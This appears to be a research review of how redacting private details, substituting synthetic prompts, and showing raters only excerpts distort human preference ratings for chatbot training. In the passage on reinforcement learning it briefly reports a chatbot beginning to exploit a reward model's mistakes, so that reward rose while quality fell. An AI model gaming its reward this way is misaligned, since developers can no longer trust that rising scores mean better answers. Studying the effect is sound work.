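When a redactor deletes a detail from a prompt, the rater can be unaware that anything is missing. Suppose a parent writes, "My son, 4 months, has a temperature. How much infant paracetamol can he have?" One answer gives 2.5 ml, the usual British dose at that age, and the other gives 5 ml, the dose from six months. If a strict redactor deletes the age, the first sentence becomes "My son has a temperature", which looks complete, but the rater can't check either dose. If a third answer asked how old the boy is, a sensible rater would choose it. Enough ratings like this would teach the chatbot to ask for information that users have just given it.

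A typed placeholder such as [PERSON] shows that something is missing, but it can make two people look like one. Suppose a user writes, "Sam says I should lend Alex £2,000, but Alex already owes Sam money." A good answer might include the sentence "Sam may be recommending this so that Alex can repay him." A muddled answer might swap the two names. After redaction, both read "[PERSON] may be recommending this so that [PERSON] can repay him", and the rater has to choose between identical sentences. The sample email in OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter has the same defect, because it uses one placeholder for both the sender and the recipient. It also masks the date of a product launch, which is not private information.

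Numbering the placeholders solves most of this problem. *Annotation of Trauma-related Linguistic Features in Psychiatric Electronic Health Records* used one label for the patient and numbered labels for other people, so that annotators could tell them apart. But numbering also lets anyone who sees the text collect everything it says about "person 1", which makes that person easier to identify.

A realistic substitute keeps the text readable, and any real name that the redactor missed is hard to pick out among the invented ones. Medical researchers use substitutes for such reasons. *An open natural language processing (NLP) framework for EHR-based clinical research*, for example, replaced identifiers with synthetic text in 369 clinical notes. But a substitute can make a correct answer false. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and a customer writes, "I bought the coat on 2 May and it's now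 30 May. Can I still return it?", the correct answer is yes, with two days left. If software replaces each date at random, with 17 April and 9 June, the gap grows from 28 days to 53. A rater who does the arithmetic will confidently mark the correct answer wrong.

Software can avoid that mistake by moving every date in the conversation, including those in the answers, by the same number of days. A shift of 11 days gives 13 May and 10 June, which are still 28 days apart. But the shift would spoil a question that depends on the actual date, such as one about a bank holiday or the end of the tax year.

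Names are probably safer to swap than dates. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues swapped names from different ethnic groups in the essays used to train automated graders and found no apparent effect. But one name in a long essay may have little effect on an automated grader, and it might have more on a human rater.

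For preference comparisons, numbered placeholders seem the best of these options, as long as raters can answer "I can't tell". Otherwise they have to guess, and their guesses will look the same as real preferences in the reward model's training data.

Another approach is to keep the details the question depends on. *PII-Bench* (2025) tested this on 200 descriptions of users, masking either every personal detail or only those irrelevant to the user's question. Masking everything left a usefulness score of 0.52 out of 1. Masking only the irrelevant details left a score of 0.89, but protected 83% of the personal information instead of all of it. Selective masking would preserve the boy's age and the date the customer bought the coat. But it requires software that can identify what a good answer depends on, and a detail may matter for reasons the user never thought of, as with the user who didn't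 connect their sore knee with their kidneys.

### Details that get through

Redaction also fails by leaving personal details in place. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The organisers had published 33,000 conversations after trying to remove every one that contained personally identifiable information.

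Yu and colleagues removed duplicates and very short prompts, then had GPT-3.5 flag names, contact details, places, organisations, job titles and dates in the remaining 12,472. It flagged more than 6,000 passages, in over 20% of the prompts. Many were false alarms, such as characters in novels. When the researchers checked samples by hand, the share they confirmed ranged from 21% for full names to 41% for job titles. At those rates, there would be about 1,200 to 2,500 sensitive passages, plus any that GPT-3.5 missed.

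Human redaction doesn't solve the problem, because people have to read the details to remove them. Removing every obvious identifier doesn't solve it either, because a job title, a town and an employer may together point to one person. Yu and colleagues conclude that redaction isn't enough and propose training on synthetic prompts instead.

A detail that the filter misses often helps raters, because the answer may depend on it. But whether the filter catches a detail depends on the user's language and phrasing, not on how relevant the detail is. Someone who writes in Turkish may therefore get less privacy than someone who writes in English, but better-informed ratings.

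### Long and personal conversations

In *Chatbot Confessions*, the largest study of personal details in chats, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public links. They used a language model to search only the users' messages for private information. The model detected some in 8.1% of conversations, most often locations, names and other background about people.

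These figures are rough. In a check of 200 conversations, the model found 69% of those that human experts considered to contain private information, and the experts agreed with 83% of the ones it flagged. It flagged about twice as many locations as the experts did. The users had also chosen to share these chats and may have revealed more in others.

Mollaeefar and colleagues split long conversations into chunks of about 15,000 characters. Only 2% of conversations had more than one chunk, and 20% of those contained private information. The rate was often above 30% beyond six chunks, and often approached or exceeded 50% beyond 12. Long conversations may simply have more room for personal details, which would explain the pattern about as well as the researchers' view that the risk accelerates as a conversation goes on. If every chunk had the same independent 8% chance of containing private information,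 39% of six-chunk conversations and 63% of 12-chunk conversations would contain some.

In the multi-chunk conversations, 60% of the 1,182 disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages, where an even spread would put 25%, so length alone can't explain the timing. Users may relax as the conversation continues. Or, as Mollaeefar and colleagues acknowledge, they may give the background first and the specifics when the task needs them. For example, somebody might discuss a complaint at length and then ask for a letter that includes names and dates. In either case, a redactor would have the most to remove near the end, and those removals would do the most damage if raters are judging the last few answers.

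Longer conversations are also more likely to contain a mistaken redaction. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) describes a name redactor for British reports of drug side effects that wrongly masked about one word in 2,000. If such errors occurred independently, a 200-word exchange would have a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 5,000-word conversation a 92% chance.

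Long and personal conversations are probably the least likely to reach a rater intact after redaction. This is an inference from how often people disclose personal details and how often redactors make mistakes. Mollaeefar and colleagues didn't measure how much of each conversation a redactor would change before rating. Many of the changes wouldn't matter. For example, masking 12 names in a chat about a novel may not affect the ratings. Changes matter more in conversations about a diagnosis, a dismissal or a debt, where good advice depends on the person's circumstances. If users also keep such conversations out of the eligible pool, raters will see fewer of them, and the ones they see will be missing more of the relevant facts.

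### Effects on labels and trained models

*Crowdsourcing on Sensitive Data with Privacy-Preserving Text Rewriting* (Mouhammad, Daxenberger and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test with human labellers. Crowd workers decided whether a flight enquiry was about the fare, whether a command to a voice assistant would add a song to a playlist, and whether the title of a hotel review was positive. Some saw text with typed placeholders. Others saw text that software had rewritten under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. The software compresses each text, adds random noise and reconstructs it.

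The researchers compared the workers' combined labels with the correct ones using F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1:

| Task | Placeholders | Private rewriting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight fares | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Playlists | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Placeholders did little harm to the labels, but the redactor had left 48% of the voice commands and 36% of the review titles unchanged. The flight enquiries are better evidence, because it altered about 94% of them and the labels remained good. A worker can recognise a question about fares without knowing the cities, but may need the date to judge advice about a coat bought on [DATE].

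The rewriting did much more damage because it tends to remove rare words, and "airfare" was one of them. Its privacy guarantee was also very weak, and when the researchers strengthened it, the score for flight fares fell to 0.23. Because no group of workers labelled the original texts, the study can't separate the effect of placeholders from ordinary mistakes, but the placeholders' effect must have been small.

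Meldau and colleagues asked an expert to read the 156 side-effect reports, out of 5,042, in which their redactor had masked something other than a name. The expert thought 22% of these were missing clinically relevant information, but after seeing the masked words put the figure at 20%, or about one in 160 of all the reports. The reports were short, though, and the redactor was meant to mask only names. On an ordinary mix of prompts, a redactor this narrow may do too little damage to notice.

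Studies of models trained on redacted text also find a small effect on average and a larger one on particular tasks. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (2024), training on redacted text lowered performance by less than 2.2% on average. The biggest loss was on a task that requires copying the answer to a question out of a passage, where the answer may be a name or date that the redactor removed. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, trained models on clinical text with patients' details masked or replaced by realistic substitutes, but tested them on finding such details, which is weak evidence about judging advice.

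*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) compares a model trained on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details with one trained on the same conversations after an automatic redactor had masked those details. The two models scored similarly on the usual measures of text quality but differed on tasks that required personal details, such as editing an email to a doctor. The model trained on the original text never left a placeholder in its answer, while the model trained on redacted text left placeholders in 36% of medical turns and 15% of legal ones. The redactor had also masked some medication quantities because they looked like dates of birth.

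That experiment trained the chatbot on example answers. A developer who trains on ratings instead must also choose whether the reward model learns from the original prompt or the redacted one. Suppose a strict redactor has hidden the kidney disease and raters prefer the ibuprofen answer. If the reward model learns from the original prompt, it is trained on an example that marks ibuprofen as the better answer for somebody with kidney disease. If it learns from the redacted prompt, the example is fair, since ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion when nobody has mentioned kidneys. But the reward model is then trained on little of the kind of detail that users will give the finished chatbot.

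*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested reward models on preference pairs containing possible personal information. With that information removed or swapped, the models still picked the preferred answer at least 99.4% of the time. This is reassuring if the details were irrelevant, as they may well have been, since more than 99% of the paper's collection included text written by language models. If the better answer depends on a detail, the same result would be a bad sign. For example, a reward model that scores the kidney-safe answer higher by the same margin with or without the diagnosis isn't using the diagnosis.

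None of these experiments tests how redaction changes people's preference ratings, and no published study seems to. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. One group of raters would compare pairs of answers with the original prompts, and another would compare the same pairs after redaction. The conversations would be invented or come from volunteers, so that nobody's privacy was at risk. The researchers would count how often the majority choice changed for each kind of missing detail. They would also need a third group to repeat the ratings on the original prompts, because the majority choice sometimes differs between groups that read the same text.

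## Written and synthetic prompts in place of real conversations

A developer can keep raters out of users' private conversations by paying people to write prompts, using conversations that volunteers agreed to publish, or having a language model imitate real prompts. Raters can then usually read every word, but the requests they see may be unlike the ones users make.

### Paid writers

Anthropic's early training data came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The company's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how these workers chatted with a model, saw two possible responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta's annotators also chose between two answers, after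 writing a prompt. Meta collected more than a million of these comparisons.

Here the rater is also the user, so a crowdworker who mentions kidney disease in turn 3 will probably remember it in turn 37, and no filter will have removed it from the conversation. But a crowdworker who doesn't have kidney disease would have to think of making that detail up.

In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of private synthetic data, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) expect recordings of contractors talking to a voice assistant to be more uniform, articulate and self-censored than real users' speech. They offer this as an illustration and don't measure it, but it's plausible, because contractors know their employer will review what they say and they don't have to rely on the assistant's answers.

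Anthropic's data also came mostly from about 20 crowdworkers, who produced roughly 80% of it. A group that small doesn't have many different illnesses, employers or landlords to ask about. Anthropic assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because that was easier to judge than whether they had picked the right responses. This rewards good writers, but many real users type something like "knee hurts what can i take".

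Paid writers are still useful for filling known gaps. If raters see too few conversations about debt, the developer can order a thousand, but this works only for problems that someone at the company has thought of.

### Conversations released with consent

The best-known public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, come from websites that offered users free access to chatbots in return for permission to collect and publish their conversations. According to *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections).

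These are real requests, and many of the conversations have several turns. But the people who made them had agreed to publication, which creates stronger selection bias than an opt-out setting does. Some probably kept their most personal questions for another chatbot, although personal details still appear in such collections. Others came to try out the models and had no problem to solve.

Collections of real conversations can be uneven. When Yu and colleagues prepared LMSYS-Chat-1M for their experiments with synthetic prompts, they removed duplicates and found that more than 16,000 of the remaining 220,000 or so prompts (about 7%) followed two templates that asked for texts about the chemical industry. These prompts may all have come from one person with a script. A developer who drew a random sample for rating would have paid people to compare many responses to the same two templates.

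The collection is also old. Its users were writing to chatbots between April and August 2023, and wouldn't have asked for the day-long software tasks that people now give AI agents. A public collection would need a steady supply of new volunteers to stay up to date.

### Imitating real prompts

A model trained on real prompts can write new ones in the same style and on the same subjects for raters to work on. This doesn't guarantee privacy, because generators sometimes memorise and reproduce parts of their training data, as Ponomareva and colleagues warn. A synthetic prompt may therefore contain a real person's address.

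Differential privacy limits that risk. Suppose a developer runs the whole process twice, once with a particular prompt in the training data and once without it. For any possible result, such as a synthetic dataset that contains a certain phone number, the guarantee is:

P(result with the prompt) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the prompt) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one prompt can affect the output, apart from a small extra allowance called delta (δ), which Yu and colleagues set at 5 in 10 million. Ignoring delta, an epsilon of 0 means the prompt has no effect. An epsilon of 0.1 means it can make a result at most about 11% more likely. Yu and colleagues used two settings for their full method, and the higher one, 5.98, means a prompt can make a result up to about 395 times as likely.

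The factor of 395 is a worst-case upper limit, and actual leaks can be much rarer. Yu and colleagues checked for leaks by planting invented phone numbers and addresses in the training prompts, then giving each model the text that came just before a planted detail. A model trained without differential privacy completed all four of the details they had planted 10 or 100 times, while the models trained with it completed none.

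However, the guarantee covers a single prompt rather than a person. If five of someone's prompts are in the data, the epsilon for that person can be five times as large, or about 30, which guarantees practically nothing. A developer can limit how many prompts it takes from each user, but then it has less data to learn from.

#### How the method works

Yu and colleagues started with 180,000 real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model. In ordinary training, every example changes the model's parameters, and an unusual example may change them a lot. Differentially private training limits how much each example can contribute and adds random noise to the total change. The model still learns patterns that thousands of prompts share, but it should not learn one person's phone number.

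They then had the model write a million prompts. These resembled the real ones but didn't match them in proportion, so a second step selected the best match:

1. Software converted each synthetic prompt to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorted the million into 1,000 clusters of similar prompts.
2. Each real prompt counted as one vote for the nearest cluster.
3. The researchers added random noise to each cluster's total, with a standard deviation of 10 votes.
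4. They drew synthetic prompts from each cluster in proportion to its noisy total.

If questions about Python made up 2% of the real prompts but only 1% of the synthetic ones, the selection would double their share of the synthetic set. It also removes nonsensical prompts. The cluster with the most votes contained Python questions, while the one with the fewest contained incoherent fragments. The selection weakened the privacy guarantee only slightly, raising epsilon from 5.94 to 5.98, because it uses the real prompts only once, to count them.

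#### What the trained models could do

To test the prompts, Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer them, then trained a smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on the prompts and answers. This model and a baseline model each answered 800 real prompts, and GPT-4 compared their answers. The baseline was trained on prompts from FLAN, a public collection built from older language-processing tasks, and its score is 50% by definition.

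| Prompts used for training | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Real | 68.9% |
| Synthetic, selected, ε = 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, selected, ε = 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, unselected, ε = 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Real, with private training of the 7B model, ε = 5.94 | 60.7% |
| FLAN | 50% |

The selection step matters more than a looser privacy budget, since selected prompts at a budget of 2.91 beat unselected ones at 5.94. The 1.1-point gap between real prompts and the best synthetic set is small enough that another 800 test prompts might have closed it. In a direct comparison, the model trained on synthetic prompts won 48% of the time against the one trained on real prompts, which also suggests that using synthetic prompts reduces quality slightly or not at all.

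They also ran reinforcement learning on a small chatbot, using 300,000 prompts. With synthetic prompts, rewards and win rates followed nearly the same curves as with real ones, while FLAN prompts gave worse results. With both the real and the private synthetic prompts, the reward kept rising late in training while the win rate fell, because the chatbot had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

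#### What human raters would add

No human rater took part in these comparisons. GPT-3.5 wrote the training answers, GPT-4 chose the winners, and the reward model was an existing one, trained on public preference data. Yu and colleagues write that a reward model should ideally learn from people's judgments of real or synthetic user prompts, but that developing one would have cost too much. Their results are good evidence that synthetic prompts can replace real ones in training a chatbot, but not that human ratings of answers to synthetic prompts would produce an equally good reward model.

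Synthetic prompts that work for training a model on GPT-3.5's answers may work less well for collecting human ratings. One of the real prompts that Yu and colleagues quote contains a medical report and asks for the date of service and the provider's name. A generator imitating this prompt has to invent the report, and if the invented report has two dates or none, a rater can't tell which answer is right. GPT-3.5 would still write an answer, and a model trained on that answer might learn something useful from its style.

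The test also left out much of the material that makes privacy hard to protect. Before training the generator, the researchers discarded every conversation that a moderation tool had flagged or that contained a redacted name, which cut the collection from about 780,000 prompts to 500,000. The method may work just as well on the roughly 280,000 discarded prompts, but the researchers didn't test it on them.

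In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) identify another weakness in this kind of test. If a strong model supplies the training data for a weaker one, the weaker model may improve because of its teacher, whatever the private data contained. In Yu and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 answered every set of prompts, so the comparison between the sets is fair. But because GPT-3.5 supplied the knowledge, the prompts mainly had to be about the right subjects, and the results might not have shown a loss of detail in them.

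Liu and colleagues therefore built a test that depends entirely on details. They invented a world of fictional creatures, wrote about 200,000 texts describing them, and used a model to write synthetic versions of the texts. They then trained a second copy of the model on the synthetic versions and asked it questions about the creatures. Each fact in the questions appeared in about 200 of the original texts.

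| Training text | Correct answers | Similarity to the original texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | – |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 92.5% | 0.83 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 0.73 |

Similarity here means the MAUVE score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely one collection of texts resembles another. With privacy protection, the texts still looked much like the originals but kept almost none of the facts. The researchers suspect this is because the protection limits how much each example can change the model during training. Unusual names and numbers would change it the most, so the limit reduces their effect the most.

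This doesn't refute Yu and colleagues, who also used MAUVE but needed less from their synthetic text. A prompt only has to pose the sort of question that users ask. It doesn't have to supply facts the model has already learned, such as what ibuprofen does. But a generator that reproduces the usual style and subjects could easily produce thousands of questions about knees without combining a sore knee with kidney disease.

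### Synthetic ratings

In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) imitate the raters' choices instead of the prompts. They sort real preference comparisons into five groups in which raters seem to value similar things, and train a small reward model on each group with differential privacy. A chatbot then writes five answers to each prompt in a public set. One of the reward models, drawn at random according to the size of its group, picks the best and worst answers, which become a synthetic comparison.

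They tried this on Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker data with an epsilon of 2. In 56.5% of comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's answers to the ones crowdworkers had chosen. The figure was 38.7% for a model trained on the original data without privacy protection.

A private imitation of real data shouldn't normally beat the original, and much of the difference probably comes from the chatbot that wrote the new answers. Gao and Yang report that their method keeps an advantage when every method uses the same chatbot. But in another of their tests, on a different dataset, changing the chatbot lowered the win rate from 60.3% to 42.3%. Training on the real data without privacy protection gave 59.1%.

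The method doesn't prevent strangers from reading users' chats, because somebody has to read and rate the real conversations before the software can imitate the ratings. It does protect users from anyone who later gets hold of the dataset or the trained model. It also relies on raters' tastes carrying over from private prompts to public ones, which is plausible for a preference for short answers but less so for a judgment about a particular illness.

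### Rare topics

Privacy noise affects small groups most. In Yu and colleagues' selection step, the average cluster gets 180 votes from real prompts. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 hardly matters for a cluster with 1,800 votes. But if a cluster has only five, there is a 31% chance that the noisy total falls to zero or below, which eliminates the cluster. There is also a 16% chance that the total reaches 15 or more, at least triple the true count.

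More data would help, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of prompts. A topic that accounts for five prompts in 180,000 would account for 5,000 in 180 million, and ten votes either way would barely change that count. A company with hundreds of millions of users is therefore much better placed than an academic team.

Extra data may not fix everything, though, because the selection step can only choose among prompts the generator has written. If the generator never wrote a prompt about kidney disease and painkillers, real prompts on that subject have no cluster of their own. They count as votes for the nearest alternative, perhaps general questions about doses, and nobody can tell from the noisy totals that this has happened.

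A fact can need hundreds of repetitions. In a second test, on recent news, Liu and colleagues found that private synthetic text started to help only when a fact appeared in around 600 articles. In the fictional world, 200 texts per fact weren't enough even at an epsilon of 100, where the model answered 13.7% of questions correctly.

Some newer methods also restrict who can see the real text, which can make rare topics even harder to capture. In Yu and colleagues' method, the developer still holds all the real prompts and trains a model on them. *DP-RFT* (2026) keeps them from the model too. The model writes samples, and software inside the protected store uses the real texts to vote on them. Only the noisy votes leave the store, and the model trains on them as a reward.

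Bao and colleagues go further and leave the text on the user's device. The device converts each message to a list of numbers and assigns it to a bucket of similar messages. Two servers, run by parties that don't share information, find the full buckets and compute a noisy average for each. A model then turns each average back into text.

Their method deliberately leaves out rare messages so that no synthetic text resembles something only a few people wrote. They count a message as rare if fewer than 100 messages in the collection are close to it in meaning. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 70% of the messages are rare, compared with 20% of a large set of Yelp reviews. The synthetic texts came close to at most 28% of all the chat messages. In one run, 424 buckets represented about 1.5 million messages.

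A message can be rare even when its topic is common. Thousands of people ask for cover letters, but a request that describes the person's career in detail may not closely resemble any other. A rater often needs that detail to judge the answer, so the rule that best protects the person also removes the prompts for which a rater's judgment would be most valuable.

A developer can fill some of the gaps by asking a language model to write the missing prompts, such as "a question about knee pain from someone with kidney disease". This uses no private data. But the developer has to know what to ask for, and Ponomareva and colleagues point out that it can be very hard even to assess the quality of synthetic data made without real data.

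### Conversations with several turns

Yu and colleagues used only the first message of each conversation. Their generator would have trained on the opening request of the 40-turn conversation about a walking holiday, but not on the diagnosis in turn 3 or the question about the sore knee.

Extending the method to whole conversations raises problems with length and repetition. Setting a low cap on how much each example could change the model also made the generator write shorter prompts, apparently because longer texts would otherwise change the model more and so are cut back more by the cap. A higher cap requires more noise. If the privacy guarantee covers single messages, it also weakens for anyone who repeats a fact, and a user with kidney disease might mention it several times in 40 turns.

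*TurnWise* (2026) builds long conversations from short ones. It takes opening prompts from a part of WildChat that was already used to train Olmo 3, an open language model, and has GPT-4.1 write earlier user messages to precede them. Some are rewordings of the prompt, as if the user had been unhappy with the first reply, and others are related questions. Each conversation has two to eight user turns, with the original prompt last.

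This is an easy way to train a chatbot on long conversations, but a poor way to test how well it uses context. The last message was originally the first in a separate conversation, so it made sense on its own. A rater could usually pick the better answer without reading the earlier messages.

Synthetic conversations could score well on the usual measures of quality even if their later turns never depended on much earlier ones. *Struct-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for structured, private synthetic text, includes conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. For these it reports how similar each question is to its reply, whether the questions have realistic lengths, and how well a classifier trained on the synthetic data predicts a conversation's topic.

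A contractor or a model can write a conversation in which the answer to a question near the end depends on a detail near the start, such as a diagnosis. The developer then knows which of two answers is better before raters see them, and can check whether the raters notice. But it is difficult to make the early detail as easy to miss as it would be in a real conversation.

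## Ratings made from excerpts of a conversation

Even if a rater is allowed to open a conversation and its text is intact, they may misjudge an answer because the screen shows only the last few turns. Showing less saves developers money. Suppose the user's messages in the 40-turn conversation about a walking holiday average 30 words and the chatbot's average 250. The whole conversation is then 5,600 words long and takes 23 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, while turns 33 to 38 take under four. A developer could buy about six ratings based on excerpts for the price of one based on the full conversation.

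### Film recommendations with and without the history

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowd workers judge replies from 40 dialogues about films. The dialogues came from ReDial, a public collection in which one person looks for a film and another recommends one, so the "system" replies also came from people. A typical dialogue has 10 or 11 messages of about 14 words each.

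Some workers saw only the current exchange, some also saw part of the earlier dialogue, and some saw all of it. Three workers judged each reply in each version, and 78 people took part in the study. In one task, they decided whether the recommended film was relevant to the user's request, yes or no. In a separate task, they also saw the user's next message and rated how useful the reply was on a three-point scale.

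Workers without any history gave the most favourable ratings in both tasks. If a user asks for "another one like that", a worker who can't see what "that" refers to has no grounds for calling any film a bad match. Agreement between workers, measured by kappa, was less uniform:

| Earlier dialogue shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

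The user's next message probably explains the difference. Workers rating relevance had only the user's request to judge by, and they agreed more when they saw more of it. When they rated usefulness, a reply such as "Thanks, I'll watch it tonight" seems to settle whether the recommendation was useful if seen alone, but the full history can contradict it. Siro and colleagues describe cases in which the recommender repeated a film that had already come up and the user then said they would watch it. Workers who saw both facts disagreed in their ratings, presumably because some went by the user's reaction and others by the repetition.

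With only 40 dialogues, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the drop from 0.68 to 0.56 could be chance. The change in the labels themselves is less likely to be chance. The usefulness labels from workers with no history matched those from workers with the full history only 15% of the time, while choosing among the three options at random would have matched 33% of the time.

In the walking holiday conversation, suppose the user answers the ibuprofen advice with "Great, I've got some in my first-aid kit." To a rater who sees only turns 33 to 39, this reply looks like proof that the advice was useful, but a rater who has read about the kidney disease in turn 3 knows that the user is about to take something harmful.

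### A first request or a summary in place of the history

Siro and colleagues also tested whether something shorter could replace the history. They gave workers the current exchange along with either the user's first request, a GPT-4 summary of the dialogue so far, or a GPT-4 statement of what the user wanted. Software found the first request by searching the opening messages for phrases such as "looking for".

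| Addition to the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| User's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 statement of the user's need | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Showing raters only the first request produced slightly more agreement than showing them the full dialogue, and gave them much less to read. It worked well because people in ReDial usually say early on what they like and don't change their minds. The summaries did less well. Workers complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions, and GPT-4 sometimes got the order of the dialogue wrong.

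People use chatbots for conversations that wander much more than these. The walking holiday conversation presumably began with a request for help with the trip. A rater who saw that request along with turns 37 and 38 could guess why the user's knee hurts, but wouldn't learn anything about the user's kidneys.

A summary could include the diagnosis if the person or model writing it realises that the diagnosis matters. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested summaries with current models, but it measured how the model's answers changed and had no human raters. It used 180 conversations, half from a commercial collection and half from PRISM, a public dataset. A model answered the last message of each conversation three times: once with the full conversation, once with the last message alone, and once with that message and a summary of up to 160 words. The model that wrote the summary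 never saw the last message. A stronger model then judged whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do.

| What the answering model saw | Materially different from the full-conversation answer | Average score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | – | 3.80 |
| Last message and summary | 30.8% | 3.78 |
| Last message alone | 44.7% | 3.31 |

If earlier turns change what the chatbot should answer, they should also change which answer a rater prefers. Some of the differences are probably chance, since a model can give two different recommendations from the same conversation. Tannenbaum generated only one answer per version, so the experiment can't show how much of the 30.8% is due to the summary. It also excluded high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests, where a lost detail could do the most harm.

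The summaries in Tannenbaum's experiment had to be useful for a question the summariser hadn't seen. In the walking holiday conversation, a summary written before turn 37 would probably use its 160 words to cover routes, boots and trains, because nothing yet suggests that the user's kidneys will matter. Writing it after the knee question helps only if the summariser can identify ibuprofen as a risk for people with kidney disease. Otherwise, the rater sees a fluent summary with no sign that anything is missing.

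Nobody seems to have repeated the film experiment with human raters comparing answers from a current chatbot. But the older experiments on other kinds of text are larger, and help explain why missing context changes people's judgments.

### Why missing context makes some raters harsher

Researchers who study online abuse have often asked people to label comments with and without the preceding comment, and their findings have been mixed.

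Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of raters. The group that saw each comment alone labelled 4.4% of them toxic, and the group that also saw the previous comment and the thread's title labelled 6.4% toxic. The difference was only five comments, but in a larger test raters also labelled more comments toxic when they had context, 1.5% of 10,000 compared with 0.6% of a different 10,000 without it. A comment like "Great argument!" looks like praise to a rater who can't see that it answers an insult.

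Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found the opposite with 8,018 tweets. Workers from the same pool labelled the tweets twice, three months apart, once with the preceding thread and once without it. They labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without the thread and 10% with it. Much of the difference came from swearing. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the association between the "abusive" label and the presence of swear words was 0.77 for tweets shown alone and 0.39 for tweets shown with their threads. In one example, a user swears while announcing that they are hanging up the phone, which looks aggressive by itself but is a joke about the previous tweet.

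Both results make sense if raters who lack context judge the words in front of them. They tend to miss offences in polite comments and to mark rude comments that the context would excuse. Because the Wikipedia comments were mostly polite, hiding the context mainly caused raters to miss offences. The tweets contained more swearing, so raters without context mainly marked tweets that they would otherwise have excused.

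*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) gives more detail on how raters judge a comment without seeing the one before it. Workers sorted 6,846 Reddit comments into hate, counter-hate (a reply that challenges hate) and neutral. Of the comments that workers called counter-hate after reading the previous comment, workers who hadn't read it called only 26% counter-hate, 55% neutral and 19% hate. Workers labelled 49% of all the comments neutral when they saw the previous comment and about 63% when they didn't, though the second figure is calculated from the paper's results. The paper's text describes the changes in the reverse direction, but its table and examples support this reading.

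In a larger test, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compared the share of raters who called each of 10,000 posts toxic with and without the previous post visible. The share was lower with context for 24% of posts and higher for 10%. The evidence that missing context makes raters harsher is weaker than these figures suggest, because ten raters judged each post without context and only five with it. If every rater had a 2% chance of calling any post toxic, regardless of context, the group of ten would be more likely to include a stray "toxic" vote. The share would then be lower with context for about 17% of posts and higher for 9%. The majority label, which is less sensitive to stray votes, stayed the same for 94.7% of posts.

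Current chatbots' answers are usually polite, fluent and plausible, so missing context should more often make raters too generous than too harsh. In the knee example it does both, and both errors favour the ibuprofen answer. To a rater who sees only turns 33 to 38, that answer looks fine and the warning about kidneys looks like a mistake, much as the swearing did without the joke.

### Translations judged by sentence or by document

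The translation experiments come closest to the preference comparisons that developers use for chatbots, because raters chose between two versions of the same text. In 2018, a team found no significant difference in quality between a machine's translations of Chinese news into English and a professional's, based on ratings of single sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested this finding in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* by having professional translators compare the same translations, some one sentence at a time in random order and others as whole articles of about eight sentences.

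When the raters judged how well the translation conveyed the original, they preferred the machine's version for 50% of single sentences but only 37% of whole articles. When they judged only the quality of the English, the figures were 32% and 22%. In one article, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who reads only one sentence may accept any of these names, because seeing that they conflict requires reading several sentences.

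That machine translated each sentence separately, so it was bound to make such mistakes, whereas modern language models can take in the whole document. Still, the result clearly shows that raters saw a real difference in quality when they read whole texts and missed it when they read excerpts. The raters also often disagreed, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32, so even professionals found many of these choices difficult.

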